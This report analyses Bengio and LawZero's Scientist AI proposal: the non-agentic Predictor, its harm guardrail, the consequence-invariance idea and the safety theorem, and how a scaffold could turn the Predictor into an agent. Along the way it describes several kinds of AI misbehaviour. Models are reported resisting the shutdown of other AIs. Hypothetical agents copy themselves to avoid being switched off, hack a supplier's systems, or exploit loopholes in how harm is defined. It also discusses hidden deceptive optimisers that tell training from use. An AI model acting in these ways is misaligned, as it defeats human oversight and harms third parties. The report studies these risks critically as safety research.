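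All of this assumes that the Predictor can correctly predict how people would react to forecasts that nobody publishes. Only one forecast is published for a given election, so there is no direct evidence of what effect the others would have had. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

### Whether intelligence brings goals with it

Some researchers doubt that a highly intelligent predictor could remain free of goals, because accuracy might give it instrumental goals, such as gaining computing power and staying switched on. This argument assumes that the predictor is trying to become or remain accurate. A thermometer is accurate because of how people built it, and it does nothing to protect its future accuracy. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly point to the laws of physics, which describe what will happen without favouring any result. These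 examples suggest that prediction does not require goals, but they do not show what training a large network will produce.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a language model that predicts text well could contain a model of the world, an agent that tries to maximise its long-run accuracy, or a deceptive agent that seeks power. All three could perform equally well in training but behave very differently afterwards, so they conclude that knowing a model was trained to predict is not enough to use it safely. They are still fairly hopeful about predictors, because prediction is a simple objective that a network may be more likely to learn as intended.

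Another argument is that a good predictor of people must be able to work out their plans, and so contains much of what an agent needs. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an agent is different from being one. For example, a program could analyze a chess position and give a 70% chance that White will sacrifice a knight. It may have to calculate why the sacrifice works, but it can do the same for Black's next move without preferring either side. This is a good reply to the claim that predicting agents requires having goals, but it is less reassuring about accidents, since a network that can already work out other agents' plans would need fewer changes to start making its own.

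*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a Scientist AI is unlikely to become agentic by accident because its training would favour simple explanations. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability, so ten bits of hidden "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. Scheming would also use up computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. But nobody knows how many extra bits a goal would take. It might take very few if the network could reuse the planning ability it already needs to predict people. The paper calls for more research on this threat.

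A more practical objection is that intelligent work requires action. A scientist, for example, has to choose experiments, look things up and run programs. Bengio and colleagues would leave these jobs to people or to the scaffold, and the Predictor would only receive the results. The whole system might then be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

Current models provide some evidence that training can produce unwanted goals, but not that intelligence alone does. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as a strategy for earning rewards, and suspects the models learned it from people, who tend to protect others like themselves. If so, the behavior came from imitating human text. A better test of whether intelligence alone produces goals would be a highly capable predictor that had never learned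 to imitate people or pursue rewards, but LawZero has not yet built one.

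## The Scientist AI: how it would be trained and what has been proved about it

Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed the Scientist AI in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their design had a world model that would generate theories to explain data, and an inference machine that would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their own uncertainty. The argument for the design's safety was mostly informal. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he later spent about eight months working out precise conditions under which he could prove something. He and colleagues published the resulting theory in July 2026. They call only what they have proved a "theorem" or "proposition", and label the rest as claims, arguments or assumptions. Most of the case for safety depends on the assumptions.

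### How a false claim enters the training data

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if someone flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat", an ordinary language model would learn to repeat it, and every extra copy would make the problem worse. LawZero would try to prevent this by first rewriting the training data, a step it calls contextualization.

Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems would be recorded as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as a "communication act", meaning that a particular source made a claim at a particular time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society stated on a web page in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record that the society said this would be true even though the claim is false.

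In training, the Predictor has to explain the records by giving probabilities to latent variables, which are statements whose truth nobody has recorded. Whenever a record has the form "someone claimed X", X itself must be one of the latent variables. For the flat-Earth page, the Predictor must therefore give a probability that the Earth is flat. It also gives probabilities to other explanations, such as that members of a group have persuaded one another of something false.

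These probabilities should follow Bayes' rule. Each explanation starts with a prior probability, which is higher for explanations with shorter descriptions, and gains or loses probability according to how well it predicts the records. The result is the posterior P(*y* | *x*, data), the probability of a statement *y* given some context *x* and all the training records.

A made-up example shows how this could protect the Predictor from being misled by many false claims. Suppose it starts with even odds on a flat or a round Earth, then receives 20 independent measurements, each ten times as likely if the Earth is round. The odds become 10²⁰ to 1 for a round Earth. It then receives 1,000 posts claiming that the Earth is flat, each five times as likely if the Earth is flat. If the posts were independent, the first 29 would outweigh all the measurements, because 5²⁹ is about 1.9 × 10²⁰. But if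 the posts come from a group whose members repeat one another, all 1,000 count for little more than one, and the odds are still about 2 × 10¹⁹ to 1 for a round Earth.

LawZero may not be able to rely on labels alone to make a network reason this way. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments in which ordinary language models were trained on false documents, some of which began with a warning that they were false. The models could easily recognise the warning when asked about it, but training on the documents could still make them believe the contents. Clear warnings weakened the implanted beliefs only when the claims were egregiously false. Labels may therefore work less well for a plausible error about a drug's side effects than for the claim that the Earth is flat. The Predictor would have a different training objective, which might reduce this problem.

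Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it. Mistakes in the "fact" category could be especially harmful, because the Predictor would treat a faulty measurement as true instead of inferring why someone reported it.

### Training the Predictor and the Explainer

The training penalty, called J, is zero when every answer matches the posterior and positive otherwise. Nobody can calculate the posterior for every statement, so the developers cannot check every answer the Predictor gives against it. They would have to penalise signs of error, including answers that contradict each other.

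For example, a user might ask how likely the author of a flat-Earth post is to bet $100 on the claim. The Predictor can answer immediately, or it can first consider whether the author is sincere. If it gives a 70% chance that the author is sincere, a 90% chance that a sincere author would bet and a 10% chance that a joker would, the answer should be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

An immediate answer of 50% would contradict this, and training would push the two answers together.

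A second model, the Explainer, proposes which latent statements to consider, and the Predictor gives their probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to letting an untrusted prover propose a proof that a trusted verifier checks. The comparison is a bit generous, because experts can read a small proof checker line by line, while the Predictor is a huge network that may be wrong. The Predictor's answer could also be wrong because the Explainer left something out. For example, if the Explainer never proposed that the author might be joking, the reasoned answer would be 90%.

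Ordinary models already have some of the consistency that LawZero wants to train. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for a probability directly and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. In one kind of problem, a model had to infer from a news source's record whether the source was careful, then judge a claim. The direct and calculated answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models did worse, and four of the seven had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

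In every model, answers with larger gaps also tended to be further from the truth, so penalising inconsistency seems a sensible way to train for accuracy. But it would not penalise a model that consistently underestimated a danger. The two best models also did well, which leaves less room for LawZero's method to improve on ordinary training, at least for short problems like these.

LawZero calls the Predictor "honest" if it reports its best approximation of the posterior, whatever effect the answer will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong because it has too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough training the Predictor will rarely be much more confident than the evidence allows, for example by giving 96% where the posterior is below 90%. However, the proof assumes that training brings the Predictor's answers close to the posterior on nearly all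 the questions people will ask. Given this assumption, the conclusion follows in a couple of lines, since an answer that overconfident would have to differ from the posterior by more than five percentage points.

The Predictor could learn what causes what from records of other people's experiments, although some critics doubt that a system that never acts can do so. Records of barometers and storms show that a falling barometer tends to precede a storm, but not whether moving the needle would bring rain. Experiments often settle such questions. Where past experiments haven't, the Predictor would divide its probability among the remaining theories until someone ran a new one, which would make it slower at some kinds of science.

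A Predictor that models communication acts could still imitate people. Someone with unrestricted access could ask for the probability of each possible next word in a con artist's email, and so rebuild an ordinary text generator. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let the public ask only about facts, not about how agents behave. Such limits would help only as long as whoever controls the system keeps them in place.

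### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event H is if it releases the answer, and how likely H is if it withholds it. It compares the two using log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The increase in risk is

Δ = log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld)

and the scaffold withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α.

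For the question "Is the Earth flat?", the Predictor's answer would be a probability very close to zero. Releasing it would hardly change the chance of harm, so Δ would be about zero and the user would receive the answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a 55% chance, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, and a threshold of 0.1 would block the answer.

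Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to small probabilities, since an increase from one in a million to ten in a million gives a Δ of 2.3. But the guardrail is much less sensitive when the danger is already high. An answer that raised the chance of a disaster from 50% to 52% would have a Δ of only 0.08 and would stay below the same threshold. A government would probably also want a limit on the absolute increase in probability.

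Small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.05, all would pass, but together they could raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their argument holds only if the guardrail keeps total risk within a separate limit, A_safe, when the Predictor's answers match the posterior exactly. They leave developers to establish this for each use. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false if a doctor urgently needs that answer.

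### Consequence invariance in a random walk

The guardrail takes the effects of an answer into account by design, but training must not reward the Predictor for causing them. Developers therefore can't use reinforcement learning on the effects of its answers, or save several versions of the Predictor and keep whichever one had the best results after release. They may add records of what happened after a release to the data for a later training run, but only as more evidence for the Predictor to explain.

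Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right. If that probability is between 25% and 75%, the marker moves right with exactly that probability. Any forecast in this range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one to publish. A Predictor could steer the marker to +10 by publishing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

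The example treats left and right alike, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them alike too:

Q(right | *z*) = 1 − Q(right | −*z*)

where *z* is the marker's position and Q is the Predictor's forecast. If it publishes 75% at +5, it must publish 25% at −5. The Predictor that steers towards +10 breaks this rule, because it publishes 75% at both positions. At zero, the only permitted forecast is 50%.

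Under the general definition, a Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answer to a question and to its rearranged version, for every rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The exact posterior always has this property because it depends only on the prior and past data.

The rule does not prevent all steering. A Predictor could hold the marker near zero by publishing 75% to the left of zero and 25% to the right, since this pattern is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether people can express them as questions. Bengio and colleagues have not analysed either point. A future in which an AI escapes human control has no obvious mirror image with the same prior probability, so it is unclear how much steering the symmetry would rule out in practice.

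The requirement also applies to the training process rather than to each Predictor it produces. A randomly initialised network will almost certainly break the symmetry, and may still do so after training. If the distribution of starting networks and the training process both treat left and right alike, Predictors that steer towards +10 and towards −10 will be equally common. But symmetry does not make either kind rare, so the safety case also needs an argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

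### The safety theorem

The theorem defines a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe over the whole period of use, compared with withholding every answer. This risk is calculated from the posterior rather than from what would actually happen, so a Predictor could pass the test and still cause a disaster if the training data contain no sign of the hazard.

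The theorem then states that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors depend on sorting Predictors into "loss bands", each containing Predictors with nearly the same training penalty J.

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the developers have set the network's numbers at random.
- C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band.

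For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in each band were dangerous before training, and training could multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof has three steps. Write *B* for a band, P₀ for probabilities before training and Pₜ for probabilities at step *t*. The total chance of a dangerous Predictor is the sum over all bands:

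Pₜ(dangerous) = Σ Pₜ(*B*) × Pₜ(dangerous | *B*)

By the definition of C_bad, training cannot increase the dangerous fraction of a band by more than that factor:

Pₜ(dangerous) ≤ Σ Pₜ(*B*) × C_bad × P₀(dangerous | *B*)

By the definition of R_shell, no band began with a larger dangerous fraction than R_shell. The probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so

Pₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ Pₜ(*B*) = C_bad × R_shell

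The proof is correct, but it is simple algebra given the assumption about C_bad. With a finite number of bands, some value of C_bad always satisfies that assumption, even if training reliably produces dangerous Predictors. In that case, C_bad would be so large that the theorem's upper bound on the probability would be 100% or more. The theorem is therefore useful only if both factors are small enough, and nobody can compute either in practice.

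The theorem compares a trained Predictor with randomly initialised networks in the same loss band. For a very accurate Predictor, these are the extremely rare random networks that happen to be just as accurate, and developers could never generate enough of them to measure what fraction is dangerous. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. This makes the result sound stronger than it is, because it suggests a comparison with typical random networks, which are harmless because they are incompetent.

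If red-teamers found many dangerous Predictors in one band, they would have good evidence that a small claimed value of R_shell was too low. But even if developers trained 1,000 Predictors and could recognise every dangerous one, finding none would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of dangerous Predictors was below about 0.3%.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that does not need C_bad. If unlimited training makes the Predictor match the posterior, and the guardrail is adequate for the posterior, the system becomes safe in the limit. But every real Predictor will have had limited training, and developers cannot use this result to work out how much is enough.

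LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), accurately presents the work as a formal case that depends on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee. It also claims that accuracy and safety do not trade off, which the theorem does not establish. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built on the Predictor.

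### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many errors that all point the same way, and that training has no reason to produce that pattern. They illustrate this with a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to many healthy users, the chatbot might need to influence each of them gradually while the Predictor kept judging its replies to be safe. With 100 important replies to each of 100 users, the Predictor would have to make 10,000 errors. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all of them would be

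(1/100)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

They call the numbers illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the answer can be completely different. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the Predictor has a single fault that makes it overlook gradual emotional dependence, and that this fault causes all 10,000 errors. The chance of all the errors is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

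The chance of each error rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, so a small change in individual error rates can accompany an enormous change in the chance of disaster. Even if the fault were not perfectly reliable and caused each error with a probability of 99.9%, the chance of all 10,000 would still be about 1 in 22 million.

A neural network's answers are likely to share faults, because the network uses the same internal numbers to answer many questions. Similarly, 1,000 posts from one flat-Earth group share a source, so they should not count as 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. A shared fault would at least be easier to find than 10,000 separate ones. Developers would probably notice it if they knew the right answers for even a few conversations in which a user slowly became dependent, and tested the chatbot's guardrail on them.

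The paper's appendix tries to estimate how rare dangerous Predictors are without assuming that errors are independent. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with a very large number of dimensions, roughly one for each possible question. A Predictor is dangerous if too much of the arrow's squared length lies in the dimensions that matter for a particular harm. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, and *m* of the *d* dimensions matter for that harm, those *m* dimensions will contain on average *m*/*d* of the squared length, and a share far above this average is extremely unlikely.

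With a million dimensions, 10,000 of them harmful, the average share is 1%. If a 2% share were enough to make a Predictor dangerous, the paper's formula would limit the chance of a dangerous Predictor to about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. However, according to the paper, training could probably increase this chance by an amount that grows with the number of harmful dimensions. If training multiplied the chance by 1.22 for each harmful dimension, the combined factor would be about 10⁸⁶⁴, which is more than enough to cancel the limit. If danger required a 50% share, the limit would be around 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ and would still be extremely small after multiplication by the same factor.

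So the argument depends heavily on how concentrated the errors have to be, which nobody has measured for a realistic harm. The paper also warns that the argument could fail if harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalises. It suggests comparing Predictors with the same loss to see whether anything the training program responds to also predicts which ones are dangerous. If so, C_bad could be large.

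### Hidden optimisers

Training might still produce a hidden optimiser, such as the deceptive agent that Hubinger and colleagues describe, which would answer well while pursuing its own goal. A commenter on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to seek goals, because goal-seeking works in many situations.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on why a Predictor is dangerous. A hidden optimiser would still have to give coordinated false answers about harm. Training would penalise these answers because they differ from the posterior, and the rarity argument would apply to them as to other errors. If the evidence suggested that an outside agent was plotting harm, an honest Predictor's answers would reflect that possibility, and the guardrail would become stricter.

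The penalty might be very small, though. Training must give safety questions some minimum weight, but there are a vast number of them. A network that lied only about one new kind of weapon might answer one in a billion of them falsely, which would hardly change its average penalty, but those few could be the ones that mattered. For such a network, the safety case depends almost entirely on C_bad being small.

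A hidden optimiser would be harder to catch if it could distinguish training from use. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers at LawZero and elsewhere tested whether ordinary models could detect one possible clue. While a model read a particular sentence, the researchers altered some of its activations, the numbers a network computes internally. They either set them to zero, a technique called dropout that is sometimes used in training, or added random noise. They then asked the model about the change.

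LawZero reports that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify the affected sentence with perfect accuracy. In a simpler test, the researchers showed each model one sentence and asked whether they had interfered with it. When they had not, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. When they interfered at full strength, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise, although three did less well.

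This suggests that a network could detect some differences between training and ordinary use, but not that any model uses such differences to deceive people. The researchers asked the models directly about the interference, and the results were clearest when it was strong. The experiment used ordinary language models, so it did not test the Scientist AI.

### Beliefs that never reach language

"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting a model to report what it has internally worked out. For example, a network might detect a hidden flaw in a program but report that the program is safe, because human reviewers would have called it safe. Wiblin describes the Scientist AI as an attempt to let anyone find out directly what a model believes by asking in ordinary language.

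The separate form for facts is supposed to make this possible, because a user can ask whether the program has a flaw instead of what a reviewer would write about it. The Explainer must also write out its reasons, and the Predictor calculates its answer from their probabilities. An explanation that looks plausible but does not support the conclusion should therefore produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

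Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because a network might hold information it cannot express as a statement. They argue that safety does not require a full solution, because hidden knowledge is harmless unless it changes the Predictor's answers. If it made many answers about harm falsely reassuring, the Predictor would count as dangerous under the theorem. This is reasonable, but it again relies on C_bad and R_shell being small.

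A more basic difficulty is that the network could misinterpret the label "fact". The facts in its training data will be statements that people have established by measurement, computation or proof. The network could learn that the label means "true", or that it means "what careful people would accept as true". Both interpretations would fit nearly all the training data, but they could lead to different answers about a flaw that no human reviewer would ever find.

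Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the intended meaning because the same words appear in many measurements, arguments, translations and contradictory claims, and a single idea of truth explains all of these more simply than a separate rule for each. They list this as an assumption and suggest testing it by rephrasing a question, translating it, asking about its opposite, or comparing the answers to "X is true" and "someone claimed X". The paper reports no such tests on a trained Predictor. Even good results would mostly come from questions whose answers people can check, where the two interpretations are least likely to give different answers.

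## Turning a safe predictor into an agent

The Scientist AI's Predictor only gives probabilities, but a short program can use them to act. The program lists possible actions, queries the Predictor for the probability that each will achieve a goal, carries out the one with the highest probability, and includes the result in its next queries. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, but the program can keep a record and include it in each one. The program and the Predictor together are then an agent, even though the Predictor has no goals and its answers are honest.

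Companies already build agents in much the same way. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes current agents as fixed language models connected to a general-purpose computer by software called a harness. The harness runs the model in a loop, and each action depends on the record so far. Someone with a copy of the Predictor could probably adapt an existing harness to it.

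### Choosing among three actions

Suppose a bakery needs flour by Friday and its usual mill has a backlog. The program queries the Predictor about three actions. The harm column gives the added chance of serious harm compared with doing nothing. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Chance of flour by Friday | Added chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder from the usual mill | 60% | 0.1% |
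| Pay extra to a mill further away | 80% | 0.2% |
| Break into the usual mill's computers and move the bakery up the queue | 95% | 20% |

Without a guardrail, the program breaks into the mill's computers, because that action has the highest chance of success. With a guardrail that rejects any action with an added risk of 1% or more, it pays the mill further away. This lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points but reduces the risk a hundredfold. If the limit were 0.05%, the guardrail would reject every action, and the program would need a safe default. Here that could be doing nothing, which would leave the bakery without flour.

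Instrumental goals can also reappear. Suppose the bakery asks the program to keep it supplied for a year. An honest Predictor might estimate a 90% chance of success, or 93% if the program first copies itself to a second server in case someone switches it off. The Predictor doesn't prefer either outcome, but a program that always picks the higher number will make the copy. If developers count escape from human oversight as harm, as Bengio and colleagues do in one example, the guardrail should reject this step.

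The guardrail is more likely to let a dangerous plan through in an agent than in a system that answers questions one at a time. Suppose 300 of 10,000 possible plans are dangerous, and the guardrail wrongly passes each dangerous plan with an independent probability of 1%. If a person picks one plan at random, the chance that it is dangerous and passes is 0.03%. A program that considers all 10,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous plan that passes. If dangerous plans also tend to be more effective, the program will often choose one.

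Small risks add up over a long task, as they do over many answers. To keep the total risk of a 200-action task below 1%, the guardrail would have to limit the risk of each action to about 0.005%, which would rule out all three of the bakery's options. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its decisions, but leave the details to future work.

### Bengio's plan for an agentic Scientist AI

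Bengio now intends to build an agent of this kind. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that his presentation of the idea "could have been better", because he had concentrated on predictors without hidden goals while most of the demand was for agents. He plans to release the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents first, then use the same principles to design an agentic Scientist AI.

The agent would score each action by how likely it is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. It would still need its guardrail, a separate limit on harm, because a high chance of success can make up for a high risk in the combined score. If success and harm are independent, breaking into the mill's computers scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 76%, and paying the mill further away scores 0.8 × 0.998, or about 80%. But if the further mill had only a 75% chance of delivering on time, its score would fall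 to about 75%, and the break-in would score higher.

Bengio would train the agent on records of what other agents did and what happened next, instead of rewarding it for results. He compares this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its surroundings work and uses that knowledge to choose actions.

Bengio would also train the action-choosing part and the guardrail together, because a separately trained agent that was much cleverer than its guardrail might exploit the guardrail's mistakes. One neural network would answer questions about which action to take and how much harm it would cause, and would estimate how far to trust each answer. Developers could then avoid training the agent to favour actions whose risk the guardrail could not estimate reliably. For example, if the network gave a plan a 0.5% risk, but its estimate was uncertain enough that the true figure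 could be as high as 30%, the guardrail would reject the plan under a 1% limit.

This seems a sensible way to reduce the problem, but it depends on the network accurately estimating where it is unreliable. If the network was confident in a wrong prediction about some danger, the part that chooses actions could make the same mistake, since both parts use the same network. Wiblin suggested that a Scientist AI would be useful as a monitor partly because it would be built so differently from the agent it monitored, and Bengio agreed. Joint training removes that independence. It also cannot help with LawZero's first planned product, because LawZero would not control how other companies trained their agents.

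*AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding safeguards that are at least partly independent of the Predictor. For instance, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms, and separate controls would give another chance to catch a mistake.

Nobody has tested an agentic Scientist AI, but researchers have tested ordinary AI agents with guardrails that predict the consequences of the agents' actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that could consult predictions, and agents whose actions the guardrail could block. In most of these tests, one model both chose the actions and predicted their effects, though its developers had not trained it for the two jobs the way Bengio proposes.

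On office-style computer tasks, blocking raised the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Three of the four completed less of their work, and the average task used 6.3 times as much text. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models.

The predictions also became less reliable further into the future. Some of the safety gains persisted even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so the agents may have benefited partly from having to reconsider their actions. These results provide little evidence about how accurate LawZero's Predictor would be, but they suggest that developers should test the complete agent, because good predictions may not lead to safe actions.

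### What the theorem leaves out

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety could be extended to an agent. The theorem he and colleagues published in July 2026 does not include that extension, and they leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work. LawZero says its team is now researching agentic extensions.

The result does not simply carry over to an agent, partly because an agent is more likely to exploit gaps in the definition of harm. Developers have to describe the harmful event H in words. Bengio and colleagues say that a description that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that a rougher description is good enough for their purposes, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. But an agent that compares thousands of plans can find ones that score well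 while doing damage the description doesn't cover. If H covers injuries and financial losses, for example, the bakery's agent might get its flour by spreading a false rumour that makes another customer cancel an order of free flour for a food bank.

The theorem also does not cover mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. It covers only harms that require many errors in the same direction, but a single error can sometimes lead an agent to do serious damage. If a Predictor wrongly estimates a 0.01% chance that opening a valve will cause an explosion, an agent running a chemical plant may open it.

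Several Predictors could also cause harm together even if each would be safe alone. Suppose two banks use separate copies to decide whether to sell a large holding. Each copy gives a 0.5% chance of a market crash if its own bank sells, so a 1% limit would allow both sales. If both banks sell at once, the chance might be 30%. To avoid this, each Predictor would have to forecast what the other bank's agent will do, which may depend on a forecast of the first bank's decision. Bengio and colleagues do not establish whether their safety properties still hold when Predictors interact.

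Deliberate misuse is probably the most serious omission. An honest Predictor would give criminals the same accurate probabilities as anyone else, and the more accurate it was, the more it would help them. The guardrail could withhold dangerous answers, but it is part of the scaffold, so anyone with full control of the system could raise its threshold, delete it, or change its definition of harm. A dictator, for example, might exclude harm to political opponents.

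LawZero answers that the Predictor's guarantee would still matter because it covers the part of the system that people cannot read. According to Bengio and colleagues, the agent's goals would be written in the scaffold, where people could audit them, rather than hidden in a neural network. The scaffold could search databases or run programs, but only to help the Predictor answer the current question more accurately. Facts in new documents would have to be separated from claims, as they are in the training data.

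This is an advantage over an agent whose goals nobody can list. If the Predictor is honest, auditors don't need to worry that it is secretly pursuing a plan, and they can use it to predict what an action would do. But they would learn less from reading the scaffold than LawZero's answer suggests. The rule "Choose the most effective action that passes the guardrail" is clear, but nobody can tell from it alone which actions will be selected, because that depends on the Predictor's answers to thousands of questions, and some of those answers will be wrong.

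Some critics doubt that a system would avoid the problem even if it only answered questions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a short online essay, points out that a truthful answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do the research. The guardrail could withhold that answer if it expected the agent to be dangerous, but it would protect people only while it remained in place, and they might lose a useful answer. The essay also argues that good science requires action. Letting the scaffold choose experiments would partly meet this objection, but the theorem would not cover the resulting agent.

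### Why a safe predictor would need rules on its use

If governments ended a halt for predictors but kept it for agents, a company with a legal copy of a very capable Predictor could turn it into a very capable agent by writing a loop around it. This would require no new training run, so inspectors would have none to detect. A release condition that tested only the Predictor would not cover this risk. Governments would also need rules about who may hold a copy, which scaffolds may use it and what counts as harm.

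The simplest precaution would be to keep the Predictor and its guardrail on secure servers, where customers could send questions but could not remove the guardrail. But a customer could still build an agent by having a program send the questions. If the program asked separately about success and harm for each of three possible actions at every step, a 200-step task would take 1,200 questions. A chemist comparing possible drugs might ask just as many, so the operator could not reliably tell agents from research by counting questions. It would have to look at what customers asked and what they did with the answers, which would be expensive and intrusive. The operator itself would have unrestricted access, so an international agreement would need some way to supervise it.

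A controller from the guaranteed safe AI agenda would be easier to release. The certificate for the battery controller covers one kind of battery, for days that begin below 40°C. Someone who stole the controller could run a battery with it but could not ask it to plan a cyberattack. They could change its settings and damage the battery, but the certificate would not cover the altered controller, so a gatekeeper would not run it.

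Some of this benefit is available even when a language model chooses the actions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) builds rules into the software tools that agents use for particular jobs. If a customer persuades an airline's AI agent to refund a non-refundable flight, the refund tool rejects the request. This guarantees compliance with every rule the tools can enforce, but the agent may still give bad advice, and the airline may not have thought of every rule it needs.

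No method can provide a similar guarantee for every possible agent. *Pandora's Toolbox* describes an agent that runs one program and then runs a second if the first ever stops. If the second program is dangerous, the agent is safe only if the first never stops, so checking the agent's safety requires determining whether the first program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Such a procedure does exist for computers with limited memory, but it can take impractically long. Engineers can avoid this problem by designing a particular controller to be easy to check, which is another reason to certify one use at a time.

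The tools for making proved controllers would still need protection. In Dalrymple's workflow, general-purpose AI helps write the world model, and a possibly superhuman AI searches for the proof. Either could be dangerous in the wrong hands, like an unguarded Predictor. But developers could keep those systems at a few secure sites and release only the finished controllers and their certificates, whereas the Predictor's customers would be paying for access to its general abilities.

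## How much time the two agendas need

Premise 4 is that researchers can finish a safe design before a halt ends. Whether this is true depends on what counts as finished. A prototype would show that a method works on a small scale, but a government deciding whether to lift a halt would need a full-size system that carries the promised guarantee. Even then, companies and states would have to adopt that system widely, or some of them would still want the AI they had given up. These stages could be years apart, so an estimate of the time needed is of little use unless it is clear which stage it refers to.

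Advocates of the two agendas have given few dates:

| Who and when | What would be finished | Time given | Money | Conditions | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joar Skalse, 2024 | Guaranteed safe AI | A "moderately short time scale", no date | No figure | "A sufficient push" on research | Narrow projects only |
| ARIA, 2024 | A gatekeeper tested in real industries | End of 2027 | £59m | A non-profit develops the machine learning | ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and turned to verified software |
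| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Controls that prevent superintelligence, with safe designs to follow | 20 years for the controls | No figure here | Countries pass and enforce laws | No halt is in force |
| Bengio, April 2026 | The Scientist AI | Less than a decade, no date | About US$35m raised, billions needed at full size | More computing, more engineers and a large funder | A theory paper and up to C$300m |
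| LawZero, reported November 2026 | First working products | 2027 | Up to C$300m | The prototypes work | Not yet due |

*A Narrow Path* sets 20 years as a target for keeping superintelligence from existing, not as a forecast of how long research will take. ARIA's date is when its funding ends. Skalse, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave no number of years but saw reason for optimism because better versions of existing techniques might be enough, without fundamental new insights. Of these, only LawZero's 2027 date is for a working general-purpose system, and it is for a demonstration.

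### The Scientist AI's two prototypes

Bengio began the work that became LawZero in spring 2024, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In January 2026 he thought researchers could build a safe system "in a reasonable number of years", Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. In April he told 80,000 Hours that it was "not something that's going to take a decade". He also wanted to speed up LawZero's engineering over the next year or two, but didn't say the system would be ready by then.

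He expects fairly quick progress mainly because the Scientist AI would use the same kinds of neural network and much the same training methods as ordinary models. Only the training objective and how the data is presented would change. If another laboratory found a way to give networks a better memory, for example, LawZero could probably use it too.

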